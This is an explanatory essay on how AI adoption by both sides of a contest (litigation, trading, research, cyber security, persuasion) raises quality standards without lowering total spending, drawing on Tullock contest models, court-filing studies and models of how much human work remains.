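# Rising quality standards when both sides of a contest adopt AI, and what happens to human work

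## Contests in which only relative quality counts

In some kinds of work, doing well earns nothing if a rival does better. Economists call this a contest. Examples include lawsuits, trading, scientific publishing, computer security and election campaigns. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of this work cheaper, often for both sides. The contestants can keep the savings or spend them on people or machines to try to beat each other.

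Two companies are in a dispute over a late delivery. Each pays a lawyer for the 40 hours it takes to research and write one good brief, and each has about an even chance of winning. The first company then buys an AI drafting tool that cuts the work to ten hours per brief. It could file the same brief and save 30 hours, or it could keep paying for 40 hours and improve its odds by filing four briefs, with more precedents and an answer to every argument the other side might raise. The second company buys the same tool and also files four briefs. Both still pay for 40 hours, and the odds are even again. Neither can go back to a single ten-hour brief on its own, because it would be up against four. The court now has eight briefs to read instead of two.

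The *prize* is what the winner gets, here a favourable ruling. The *judge* is the person, rule, or physical or market outcome that decides the contest. The *standard* is the quality or quantity of work that a contestant needs for a given chance of winning. In the delivery dispute, the standard for even odds rose from one brief to four. Adoption was *one-sided* while only the first company had the tool and became *two-sided* when the second bought it. The *ratchet* is the process in which both sides reinvest what a more efficient method saves, so that the standard rises and does not fall back. It depends on that reinvestment, which may not happen. If the court had allowed each side only one 20-page brief, the companies could have spent a little longer polishing it, but eventually they would have kept the spare hours.

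American federal courts show something close to this pattern. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, matched 46 million docket entries (the log of motions, responses, orders and hearings) to civil cases. Cases where at least one party had no lawyer averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days before capable AI tools arrived, and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%. In cases with lawyers, the average rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Outcomes changed much less. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% in the earlier period and 63% in the later one. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and self-represented parties won outright less than 1% of the time throughout.

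This evidence is weaker than the delivery dispute might suggest. Shah and Levy compared one group of cases with another and did not count each side's filings within the same lawsuit, and some docket entries are the court's own. They call their study descriptive because everyone got the tools at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* adds that rising household debt and a retreat in federal enforcement also push people into court without lawyers. It also says outcomes may have improved, because outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Hardship is a serious rival explanation for the number of people who sue, but it does less to explain why cases with lawyers also have more docket entries.

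### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish three things that discussions of productivity tend to blur. Inputs are what goes into legal work, such as talent, billable hours and software. Outputs are what the work produces, such as motions, briefs and contracts. Outcomes are what the client cares about, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. AI reduces the input needed for each output, but whether it reduces the input needed for each outcome depends on the opponent. When the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' outputs and both sides produce more, they argue, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward".

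A will, by contrast, succeeds if it is valid and passes on the estate as its author wished, and a neighbour's better will does not make it less effective. Curl and colleagues name estate planning as legal work that avoids the problem. An ordinary tax return avoids it too, because the rules determine whether it is correct and nobody gains from making a correct one longer. For such work, cheaper drafting can simply make the service cheaper. Wills and tax returns can still lead to contests, when heirs fight over a will in court or when a company pays accountants to find a reading of the tax code that the revenue authority will try to defeat.

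Drafting a contract is more adversarial than drafting a will, because each side's lawyers try to outwit the other over wording and disclosure. But Curl and colleagues rate it as less adversarial than litigation, because a good contract can leave both parties better off. American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. That looks like escalation between opposing lawyers, but the legal scholar John Coates, whom they cite, sees the growth as a valuable response to new legal risks, and page counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

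People who sue without a lawyer have so far filed better-looking complaints without getting better outcomes. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used three features of style to flag federal complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, against 53.6% of the others. The win rates were 6.4% for flagged cases and 8.4% for the others, but only 47 flagged cases had reached a clear judgment, about three of them wins, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI hurts a case, because people with weak claims may use it most.

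Flags of this kind also need careful interpretation. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, compared with almost none in 2022. But it also reports that a single detector marked anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings.

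Contests could be expensive even before AI. Economists use the term *rent dissipation* for the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $1 million to litigate, half on each side, so the parties together spent at least as much as the amount in dispute. Some of that spending may lead to better decisions, if good briefs help a court reach the right answer. Some of it only puts pressure on the other side, because the side with the higher costs tends to settle on worse terms, and lawyers have long used discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, to raise their opponents' costs.

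### Four contests and their judges

Four contests supply most of the evidence on what happens when AI reaches both sides.

| Contest | Rivals | Prize | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Traders and fund managers | A trade's profit | The market price |
| Science | Researchers and their teams | A publication slot | Editors and peer reviewers |
| Cyber attack and defence | Intruders and the people who protect a system | An unbreached system or, for the intruder, a way in | Whether the attack works |
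| Persuasion | Campaigns, advertisers, job applicants | A vote, a sale, a job | The person whom they address |

None of these contests is purely *zero-sum*, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A trade can make prices more accurate, a sound paper is useful to people who never heard of the papers it beat, and a software repair protects everyone who installs it. The contests also differ in how much work can be judged. A market price can reflect any amount of research, and a break-in works or fails regardless of how many attempts came before it, but editors, voters and courts have limited time.

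Danish judges complain that statements of claim have become too long, according to Colliander's *120 sidor om en trasig bil* (2026) ("120 pages about a broken car"). One chief judge said that a small civil case, such as one over a defective car, should need three or four pages. These documents now run to as many as 120 pages, with long excerpts from judgments and passages on human rights. A court must as a rule examine every legal question that a party raises, so a hearing that used to take a day can take a day and a half. The judges suspect AI but cannot prove it. To limit this kind of escalation, courts can cap the length of filings. Denmark's Supreme Court already recommends a maximum of 10 to 20 pages, and lower-court judges have discussed following it.

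*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, treats the courts as one case among many. Magazines, journals, legislators and employers had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. The effort in a letter was also a *signal*, visible work from which the reader infers ability or effort they cannot see. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because so many of them came from AI. Other institutions responded by using AI themselves. Reviewers use it to assess papers, employers to read applications, and courts to triage cases.

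Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, also from 2026, calls each of these an arms race, in which adversaries constantly expand their use of a common technology to gain an edge. Any advantage is likely to be temporary, and the companies that sell the AI profit whichever side is ahead. The pattern predates today's models. In 2017, American broadband providers had millions of fraudulent comments against internet regulation sent to the Federal Communications Commission, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions on the other side.

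Both essays rely on examples, and neither measures how much human work such a race adds or removes. They also use one name for two different relationships. The broadband providers and the student were rivals, while an agency that sorts their comments with AI is a judge trying to get through them all. A faster judge does not end the race. Once AI reads the submissions, human reading time no longer limits their volume, so each contestant has a reason to send more. Schneier notes that Brazil's courts began using AI to triage cases and then faced a growing number of cases that people had filed with AI's help.

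### Who does the extra work

Keeping a "human in the loop" can mean giving a person any of three jobs. A person can do part of the work, such as writing a legal argument. A person can check the work, such as by reading an AI's draft for precedents that do not exist. Or a person can make the final decision, as when a court rules or a client accepts a settlement. A rising standard affects each job differently. The work of doing and checking grows with the number of briefs. A case needs only one ruling however many briefs the parties file, although the ruling takes longer to reach. Rules also keep AI out of some decision-making. Shah and Levy note that current guidance forbids American federal judges to draft opinions with AI. Curl and colleagues therefore see the speed of human decision-makers as a limit on how much faster AI can make legal work, unless people give up some of their oversight.

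In late 2026, AI agents increasingly perform professional tasks from start to finish, without a person reviewing every page. An agent is a program that takes a goal, plans the steps, carries them out using search engines, files and other software, and corrects itself along the way. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are struggling with the volume of code that bots send them. Law is one of the harder tests for agents. In October 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI ran a benchmark of multi-step legal assignments, and the best model fully passed about a quarter of them, according to Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Their employer produces legal benchmarks of its own, though not this one. The score reflects one moment in a fast-moving field, and it already includes whole assignments completed without human work.

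Two rival predictions both have the standard rising, but they differ on the *human share*, the part of a contestant's spending that pays for human work. The first is that the extra work keeps people employed, because once both sides have the same tools, what skilled people add decides who wins. The second is that machines do the extra work too, and the people who remain make the decisions or only sign. The outcome depends largely on how easily AI work replaces human work, which economists measure as the *elasticity of substitution*. Below 1, the two mainly complement each other, and above 1, they mainly replace each other. The two companies in the delivery dispute kept paying for 40 hours each only because every brief still took ten hours of a lawyer's time. With a tool that needed no lawyer, they could file 40 briefs each without paying for any hours.

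Spending alone will not show which prediction is right, because it can rise with hardly any increase in human work. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms took in 13% more revenue in 2025 while their billable hours stayed nearly flat. They suggest that clients who care most about price are moving work to cheaper firms, which lets the expensive firms charge more for the work that remains.

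Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, made the first prediction before the current generation of AI. In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, a lecture in Washington in April 2018, Turner (2018) discussed the long-run effects of automation, using "robots" for any machine, hardware or software, that can do any sort of work. In a later essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *The Zero-Sum Economy*, he asked what people will do when machines make the shoes and run the shops. One answer is leisure, but given human nature, he thought many would probably go into zero-sum competition instead, and that almost all human work might end up there. His list of such work includes cyber criminals and the experts who repel them, lawyers, financial traders, brand advertisers, rival policy campaigners, and tax accountants along with the revenue officials who face them. He expected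 a very unequal economy, with enormous incomes for a few.

As evidence, Turner pointed to finance and business services, which had grown from 15% to 18% of American jobs in 20 years. He conceded that zero-sum work is inherently difficult to measure. The category is also broad enough to include plenty of work that isn't zero-sum. A bigger difficulty is that Turner imagined machines taking over production while people kept working in the contests. AI has instead reached the lawyers, traders and campaigners on his list while much physical work still needs people, so the contests may not be the refuge he described.

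## Contest models: why cheaper work leads to more work

Turner expected contests to absorb the effort that machines free up elsewhere. A standard economic model of contests has a similar result. When the work gets cheaper for everyone, contestants produce more of it and spend the same amount in total. Gordon Tullock developed the model to study *rent-seeking*, which means spending money to win an existing benefit, such as a monopoly, without creating a new one. As Corchón explains in *The theory of contests* (2007), the same mathematics covers lawsuits, lobbying, research prizes and party advertising.

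### The symmetric contest

Suppose n identical contestants compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much quality, x, to produce and pays c for every unit. Quality here stands for anything that sways the judge, including sheer quantity. If a contestant's rivals produce Y between them, its chance of winning is its own quality over the total:

chance of winning = x / (x + Y)

Its expected payoff is the prize times that chance, minus the cost of the work:

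payoff = Vx / (x + Y) − cx

It pays to add quality as long as another unit adds more to the expected prize than it costs. Differentiating the chance of winning with respect to x shows that a small increase in quality raises the chance at a rate of Y/(x + Y)². The contestant therefore stops where

VY / (x + Y)² = c

Because the contestants are identical, they all stop at the same x. The rivals' total is then (n − 1)x and the overall total is nx. Substituting these and solving for x gives each contestant's quality:

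x = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

Multiplying by c gives what each contestant spends, (n − 1)V/n². Multiplying by n gives what they spend together:

total spending = (n − 1)V / n

The unit cost c appears in the formula for quality but not in the formula for spending. Rent dissipation, which is total spending divided by the prize V, equals (n − 1)/n, or half the prize with two contestants and 90% of it with ten. Corchón proves that this is the contest's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice.

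Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and a unit of quality costs 10. Each produces 2.5 units, spends 25, wins half the time and expects a payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. An AI tool then cuts the unit cost to 1 for both. Each now produces 25 units, so an even chance of winning takes ten times as much quality as before. Each still spends 25 and expects a payoff of 25.

The cost of a unit of quality cancels because only the ratio of the two sides' quality affects the odds. If both sides multiply their quality by ten, the odds stay the same. At even odds, 1% more quality raises the chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25 when the prize is 100. It also adds 1% to the contestant's spending. The gain equals the added spending when the contestant spends 25, whatever the price of a unit of quality. More generally, in a two-sided contest of this kind for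 a prize worth V, a contestant who wins with probability p spends p(1 − p)V, which is largest at even odds.

The model does not say how much of the 25 goes to people and how much to machines.

### When only one side adopts

Suppose only one contestant has the tool, so its unit cost is 1 and its rival's is 10. Each contestant adds quality until an extra unit is worth only what it costs to produce. Dividing one contestant's condition by the other's shows that the adopter produces ten times as much quality, so it wins 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. By the rule p(1 − p)V, each side spends about 8.3.

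| Who has the tool | Quality | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 each | 25 each | 50% | 25 each |
| One: the adopter | 8.3 | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 |
| One: the rival | 0.8 | 8.3 | 9% | 0.8 |
| Both | 25 each | 25 each | 50% | 25 each |

When only one side uses AI, the technology looks like an ordinary gain in productivity. The adopter spends a third of what it used to, produces more than three times the quality and wins nearly every time. The rival cuts its quality from 2.5 to 0.8 because matching the adopter would cost too much. Total spending falls from 50 to about 17. All of this reverses when the rival adopts AI too, so a company that measures its returns on AI before its competitors catch up will overestimate the gains it can keep.

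The payoffs in the table don't include the price of the tool. If the rival has not adopted, buying the tool raises a contestant's payoff from 25 to 82.6, so it is worth buying at any price below 57.6. If the rival has adopted, buying it raises the payoff from 0.8 to 25, so it is worth buying below about 24. At a price of 10, each side does better by buying whatever the other does, and both end up with 15 instead of 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it arises at any positive price below about 24. If the tool is free, both adopt it and still get 25. Between about 24 and 57.6 only one side buys, and above that neither does.

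*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies the same reasoning to research assistants competing for doctoral places. A professor who uses AI to increase an assistant's visible output improves that assistant's chances and lowers everyone else's. As more assistants have impressive records, each record counts for less, and competition cancels out the gains from the technology.

The use of lawyers in real disputes offers a test of this dilemma. From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey settled pay disputes between towns and their police or fire departments by final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) estimates what each side gained by hiring a lawyer or similar agent. Employers and unions gained about the same amount when only their side hired one, so when both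 did, the effects roughly cancelled and both sides paid for their agents. Over time nearly everyone hired a lawyer, although agreeing not to would have been cheaper and the lawyers did not appear to change the outcomes. The paper finds some evidence that lawyers were useful in the early years, when they moderated their clients' biases. It also reports strong individual incentives to hire lawyers in dismissal grievances, Pittsburgh court arbitration and Californian custody cases.

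In theory, parties that meet repeatedly can escape the dilemma, because each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. The towns and unions of New Jersey had long-term relationships and still ended up with the costly outcome. A limit that someone else enforces is more reliable. In the invented example, suppose the judge refuses to look at more than 2.5 units from either side after both have the tool. Each contestant then spends 2.5, wins half the time and expects a payoff of 47.5. Danish judges have discussed page limits, which would work the same way.

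### Conditions that change the result

The result depends on how costs rise, how the judge responds to quality and who takes part. Corchón reports that the economist Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that a short list of properties leads to a family of rules that includes Tullock's. One of these properties is that removing a contestant leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Corchón calls this debatable and gives the example of a three-team league. The first team always beats the second, and the second always beats the third, but the third beats the first half the time. When that happens, the second team wins the league. If the third team leaves, the first wins the league every time instead of half the time.

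**Rising unit costs.** People get tired and good ideas run out, so each further gain in quality often costs more than the last. Economists describe this with a convex cost, such as cx^γ with γ above 1. Dissipation then falls to (1/γ)(n − 1)/n, as *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) notes. With γ = 2, each of two contestants spends 12.5 instead of 25. Spending still doesn't depend on the cost level c, but a tenfold drop in c now multiplies quality by only about 3.2. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that the factor 1/γ arises because a contest with these costs is equivalent to one with constant unit costs and a judge who responds less sharply to differences in quality.

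AI might also lower γ, because software can produce the hundredth draft for about the same price as the first, while an exhausted employee cannot. If AI moved γ from 2 to 1, total spending in the two-sided contest would double from 25 to 50, on top of any increase in quality.

In Tullock's general model, each contestant's quality is raised to a power τ before the comparison, so a higher τ makes a small lead more decisive. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each contestant an expected payoff of V(1/2 − τ/4) when two contestants with constant unit costs compete for a prize V. When τ reaches 2, they spend the whole prize. This may be one reason the parties to small patent cases spend as much as the amount in dispute, although they may also care about future cases and reputation.

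**Luck.** In another family of models, the judge sees effort plus a random error, and contestants above a cutoff win. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) studies a very large contest of this kind, such as a grant round in which a fixed share of applicants win. When effort e costs Ae², each contestant's effort is proportional to V/A and its spending to V²/A, so halving A doubles both. Cheaper work raises spending in this model because an extra unit of effort improves the odds by the same amount however much everyone else does. The increase has limits, because the formula can fail once effort becomes very cheap, and contestants can stay out if they expect to lose money.

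**A larger prize and more entrants.** Doubling the prize doubles spending in the Tullock model and quadruples it in Azrieli and Chambers's. More entrants also raise total spending, though each one spends less. With a prize of 100, two contestants spend 25 each, for a total of 50, and ten spend 9 each, for a total of 90. Each of n contestants competing for a prize V then has V/n² left on average, so new ones enter until that no longer covers the cost of entering. If entering costs 4, five contestants take part, and if it costs 1, ten do. In both cases, the contestants' combined spending on entering and competing equals the whole prize.

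Grant competitions may be an example of contests that have become easier to enter. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research proposals that observers associate with AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero. The paper leaves to future research the case that matters most for human work, in which applicants combine their own effort with AI.

**Signals of ability.** In Frankel and Kartik's main model, people work to signal their ability, and the effort uses up a share β/(β + σ) of the benefit they get from the signal. Here β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability, and σ measures how much easier the work is for abler people. Making the task easier for everyone by the same factor does not change this share, because people do more work until it distinguishes abler people from others again. This matches the Tullock result, though luck plays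 no part in this model. AI could still increase the share lost if it helped weaker people most, because σ would fall. With β and σ both equal to 1, half of the benefit is lost, and if σ falls to 0.5, two-thirds is lost.

**A clear leader.** The adopter in the invented example faced a rival that had nearly given up. In a contest with several rounds, this can happen even when both sides have the same technology. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lucky early win can turn an even race into a lopsided one. The laggard then sees little point in trying, and the leader can win without much effort. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of wins ahead, total spending stays well below the prize even if the required lead is very large.

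Spending approaches the full value of the prize only if the lead can always change hands and the leader still has a reason to work. One example is a contest won by the first player to win many rounds in a row. Deng and colleagues connect this to the "Red Queen effect" in technology and evolution, where competitors keep running just to stay in place. In a contest between AI users, a new model that both sides can buy might erase the leader's advantage and keep both spending. If only one side has access to the best model, the other may give up.

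According to Dickson et al., laboratory subjects in Tullock contests routinely spend more than these equilibria predict because the stakes are small. An extra unit of money matters less to people as they get richer, so contestants spend more relative to the prize when it is small than when it is large. Large prizes may therefore attract less spending than the formula implies.

### Attackers and defenders

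The contestants in these models do the same kind of work, but attackers and defenders in cyber security do not. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adapts the Tullock model to this case. Let q be the chance of a breach before either side uses AI. If the defender invests D in AI and the attacker invests A, the chance of a breach becomes

chance of a breach = qh / [qh + (1 − q)(1 + δDs)]

Here s measures the breadth of threat signals (alerts, logs and other traces of attack) that the defender can process. Both h and δ depend on the attacker's investment A. *Amplification*, h, starts at 1 and grows with A, whether or not the defender has any AI. *Erosion* is the fall in δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI, as attackers learn to evade a detector or overwhelm the staff who sort its alerts.

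Suppose that the chance of a breach starts at 10%, and that defensive AI with δDs = 4 cuts it to 2.2%. If the attacker's investment doubles h, the chance rises to 4.3%. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 6.9%. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, erosion (the fall in δ) can matter as much as amplification (the rise in h). Erosion has no effect if the defender has no AI, and the attacker gains more from it as the defender adds AI.

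Bono compares the two sides with an *arms race ratio*, which is the increase in breach risk from one more unit of attacking AI divided by the decrease from one more unit of defensive AI. When the ratio is below 1, the defender's next unit has the larger effect. Before either side invests, the ratio is α/(δ₀s), where α is the potency of the attacker's first unit of AI and δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of defensive AI. The ratio rises as the defender invests, both because the defender has already made the easiest gains and because the attacker has more defence to erode. More defence still lowers the chance of a breach, but the effect of each further unit shrinks relative to that of a unit of attacking AI.

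The race settles because both sides face diminishing returns. Bono works out the defender's best reply to every level of attack, then substitutes it into the attacker's payoff. The result is a function with a single peak, so there is at most one point where both sides invest and neither wants to change. If the two sides keep adjusting towards their best replies, they reach that point wherever they started. A defender that invests late reaches the same point but suffers more breaches on the way. The proof requires that defences do not erode too fast, since very fragile defences can produce several points where neither side wants to change.

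Even in a stable race, both sides settle at high spending when erosion is steep. The formula for the resting point also implies that cheaper attack tools increase the attacker's investment and the chance of a breach. In Bono's simulations, the defender's best reply is to invest more as well, so defenders pay more for worse protection. By contrast, cutting the unit cost of defence to a quarter halves the chance of a breach for a given level of attack. These results assume fixed technology, and a more capable model moves the resting point.

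Most organisations have many ways in, such as email accounts, laptops, servers and suppliers. Bono calls each one an attack surface. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process signals and must divide it among N surfaces, the initial ratio becomes

αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here γ, which is unrelated to the cost exponent above, measures from 0 to 1 how much a signal on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 with one surface, which favours the defender. With ten unlinked surfaces, it rises to 5. Doubling the defender's signal capacity lowers it only to 2.5. Linking the signals halfway instead (γ = 0.5) lowers it to 0.9, and linking them fully returns it to 0.5. A more general version also lets processing capacity grow with the number of surfaces, which makes the links less important.

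This is why Bono ranks shared signals above private spending, but the formal result only concerns one organisation that links its own systems. The claim about sharing between organisations is an economic argument, which Bono does not derive from a model with many defenders. An attacker chooses the target with the highest expected gain, so a company that strengthens its own defences partly pushes the attacker towards someone else. Companies will therefore tend to overspend on their own defences. A shared pool of threat signals helps everyone with access to it, but each contributor gets only part of the benefit, so companies will tend to share too little.

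The model also treats linking signals as free, which overstates its value relative to other investments. Linked signals can't prevent a break-in through a supplier's compromised software, although they can help catch the intruder afterwards. A well-funded attacker facing good detection may switch to simpler attacks rather than give up on the target.

### When extra quality is useful

Whether the extra work is wasted depends on what it does for people outside the contest. Corchón separates contests that have no value to society, such as fights over monopoly rights, from those that have some, such as research and development. A planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidise many of the second.

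Cheaper work makes this difference larger. In the invented example, the two contestants spend 50 in total both before and after they adopt the tool, while their combined quality grows from 5 units to 50. If each unit is worth 2 to outsiders, the outside benefit grows from 10, a fifth of the spending, to 100, twice the spending. If outsiders get nothing, the 50 is as wasteful as before. If someone has to read the work at a cost of 0.5 per unit, as a court must, the total cost of reading rises from 2.5 to 25.

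Sometimes the additional quality makes the prize more valuable, as when research by all the competitors improves the product that the winner can sell. Corchón's model includes this effect, which makes spending rise as work gets cheaper. If every unit of quality adds 0.5 to the prize of 100, each contestant spends about 26 when a unit costs 10 and 50 when it costs 1. At the lower cost the prize is worth 150, but each contestant still expects a payoff of 25 because the extra spending cancels the increase in the prize.

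Work that only signals ability can be useful too, if it puts people in the right jobs. Frankel and Kartik compare a labour market in which workers signal their ability with one in which employers treat everyone as average. Signalling is worth the effort when workers differ widely in ability, or when the work is much easier for abler workers. If most applicants are similar, employers do better treating everyone as average.

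In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model contestants who divide their time between creative effort, which depends on their expertise, and mechanistic effort, which follows clear rules. AI makes only mechanistic effort more productive. Both kinds of effort raise a contestant's score, but only creative effort produces what the organiser wants. Competition leads weaker contestants to do more mechanistic work than they would alone. If AI becomes capable enough, everyone relies on it, scores no longer reflect ability, and the contest no longer helps the organiser choose among contestants.

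To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Stronger contestants used clearly more creative techniques and about the same number of mechanistic ones, and they scored roughly 4% higher. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the data support the claim that scores are informative when AI is weak, but they do not test the predicted collapse. The model also assumes that AI helps only with mechanistic work, which is harder to defend now that agents complete whole assignments.

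Their remedy is to reward the top performers more steeply, because larger differences between prizes lead contestants to put in more creative effort. But in Frankel and Kartik's model, concentrating the reward on fewer winners increases the share of it that contestants use up in competing. An organiser who wants better work may therefore have to accept more wasted effort from the losers.

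## Models of how much human work remains

Cheaper work leaves total spending unchanged in a Tullock contest, but the model treats each contestant's budget as a single sum. The share still spent on people depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work.

### One budget, two kinds of work

The following example is invented. Two contestants again compete for a prize of 100 and spend 25 each. They produce quality from human work, which costs 1 per unit, and AI work, which also costs 1 at first. Both kinds count equally, so each side spends 12.5 on people and 12.5 on AI. The price of AI work, p, then falls to 0.1 for both sides.

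The elasticity measures how far contestants shift towards AI when it gets cheaper. If σ is 2, a tenfold fall in price leads them to use 10², or 100, times as much AI work for every hour of human work. Each unit costs a tenth as much, so their spending on AI rises from 1 to 10 for every 1 they spend on people. If σ is 0.5, they use only 3.2 times as much AI work per human hour, and their spending on AI falls to 0.32 for every 1 they spend on people. In general, they spend p^(1−σ) on AI for every 1 on people, which gives

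human share = 1 / (1 + p^(1−σ))

Before the price fall, the human share is 50% whatever σ is. Afterwards, the results diverge:

| σ | Human share | Rise in the standard | Each side pays people | Each side would pay people if the standard stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.3 times | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 5.5 times | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that a rule, such as a page limit, holds both sides to their original quality. With σ at 0.5, each side would then spend 10.8 in total, including 8.2 on people, and would keep the other 14.2.

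The ratchet always keeps more human work than a fixed standard would, because at the same prices 2.3 times the quality takes 2.3 times the human work. But it raises human work above the original 12.5 only when σ is below 1. The ratchet's effect is largest when σ is 2, where it multiplies human work by 5.5 compared with a fixed standard, but people still receive less than a fifth of what they did before. Harder competition could not restore the original 12.5, because each side would have to spend 137.5, which is more than the whole prize.

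The amount paid to people also depends on whether one side or both have the cheaper AI. Suppose σ is 1 and only one contestant has it. That contestant wins 76% of the time, and each side cuts its spending to 18.3, of which people receive 9.1. When the rival gets the cheaper AI as well, each side goes back to paying people 12.5. A study of the first adopters would therefore record a loss of human work that two-sided adoption later reverses. With σ at 2, two-sided adoption reverses little of the loss, since the first adopter pays people 1.2 when it alone has the cheaper AI and 2.3 once its rival has it too.

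The example holds the wage at 1. If few people have the necessary skill, higher demand for them may raise their pay instead of creating more hours of work.

### Steps that only people can do

Most work consists of several steps, and σ is low when AI can do some of them but not others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the remaining human steps weak links. In its model of the American economy, the elasticity between tasks is below 1, which makes every task essential. If machines supplied unlimited amounts of every task except one, total output would equal only the output of that last task. Using the paper's baseline elasticity of 0.3 in the invented contest would raise what each side pays people from 12.5 to 20.8.

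They base the figure partly on a large literature about capital and labour, which almost always finds elasticities below 1. The history of computers also suggests an elasticity below 1, because the price of computing power fell faster than its use grew as it became abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

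The low elasticity of 0.3 is less reassuring for workers than it looks, because it applies only while the list of automated tasks stays the same. Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within any single task, so people lose a task entirely once a machine does it more cheaply. When the list grows, capital therefore replaces labour more easily than 0.3 suggests. The list has grown a lot, and they estimate that American businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if it had not changed since then. That estimate is preliminary and relies on asking ChatGPT when each task became automated, a step they call "heroic".

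Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An agent that plans its own steps takes over some of those decisions.

The O-ring model in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) links steps even more tightly. It assumes that their qualities multiply, so one bad step spoils the rest. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares this to a cook who follows most of a recipe. Suppose a brief takes five steps and a lawyer does each at 90% quality. The brief's quality is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If AI does four of the steps perfectly, it rises to 90%. Improving the lawyer's remaining step from 90% to 95% now adds five points, up from about three before. The lawyer also has more time to spend on that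 step.

Workers' income can therefore rise even as AI takes over most of their tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that popular indices of AI exposure, which add up the tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. But the gain comes from partial automation, because a lawyer has nothing left to concentrate on once AI also does the last step.

Whether some steps will always need humans is disputed. Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that they will, because AI learns from records, and some skills, such as a teacher's ability to notice that a student has stopped listening, come from experience that no record contains. If a task needs both kinds of skill and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, AI alone produces nothing, however cheap computing becomes, so some human work would always remain.

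To see which jobs the floor would protect, Wong scored 746 occupations on how much they involve dealing with other people. Popular measures of AI exposure give nurses and primary school teachers high scores, alongside office clerks and paralegals, although nurses and teachers deal with people much more. This suggests that the measures overlook something, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn it. If AI can get the missing experience from recordings or its own dealings with people, the floor disappears. Under Wong's argument, a counsellor would also be better protected than a trader, whose success depends on a price that is the same whoever placed the order.

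In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which automation produces data that makes further automation possible. They derive the conditions under which the economy ends up partly or fully automated. Even on the path to full automation, the share of tasks that people do eventually declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

### Checking, judging and speed

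Sometimes AI can do a step, but a person has to check the result. Suppose σ is 2 in the invented contest and every unit of AI work also needs 0.2 units of human checking. AI work costs 1.2 per unit before the price fall and 0.3 afterwards. Each side's payments to people rise from 15.5 to 18.6, of which 12.8 is for checking. So people can gain even when AI replaces them easily, although most of their paid work is now checking. If better tools cut the checking to 0.02 units per unit of AI work, payments to people drop to 6.4.

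Firms can also cut checking by reorganising the work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several adjacent ones as a chain, without a person in between. They show that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can fail, because a firm may leave a step to AI to avoid breaking the chain, even when a person has the relative advantage there.

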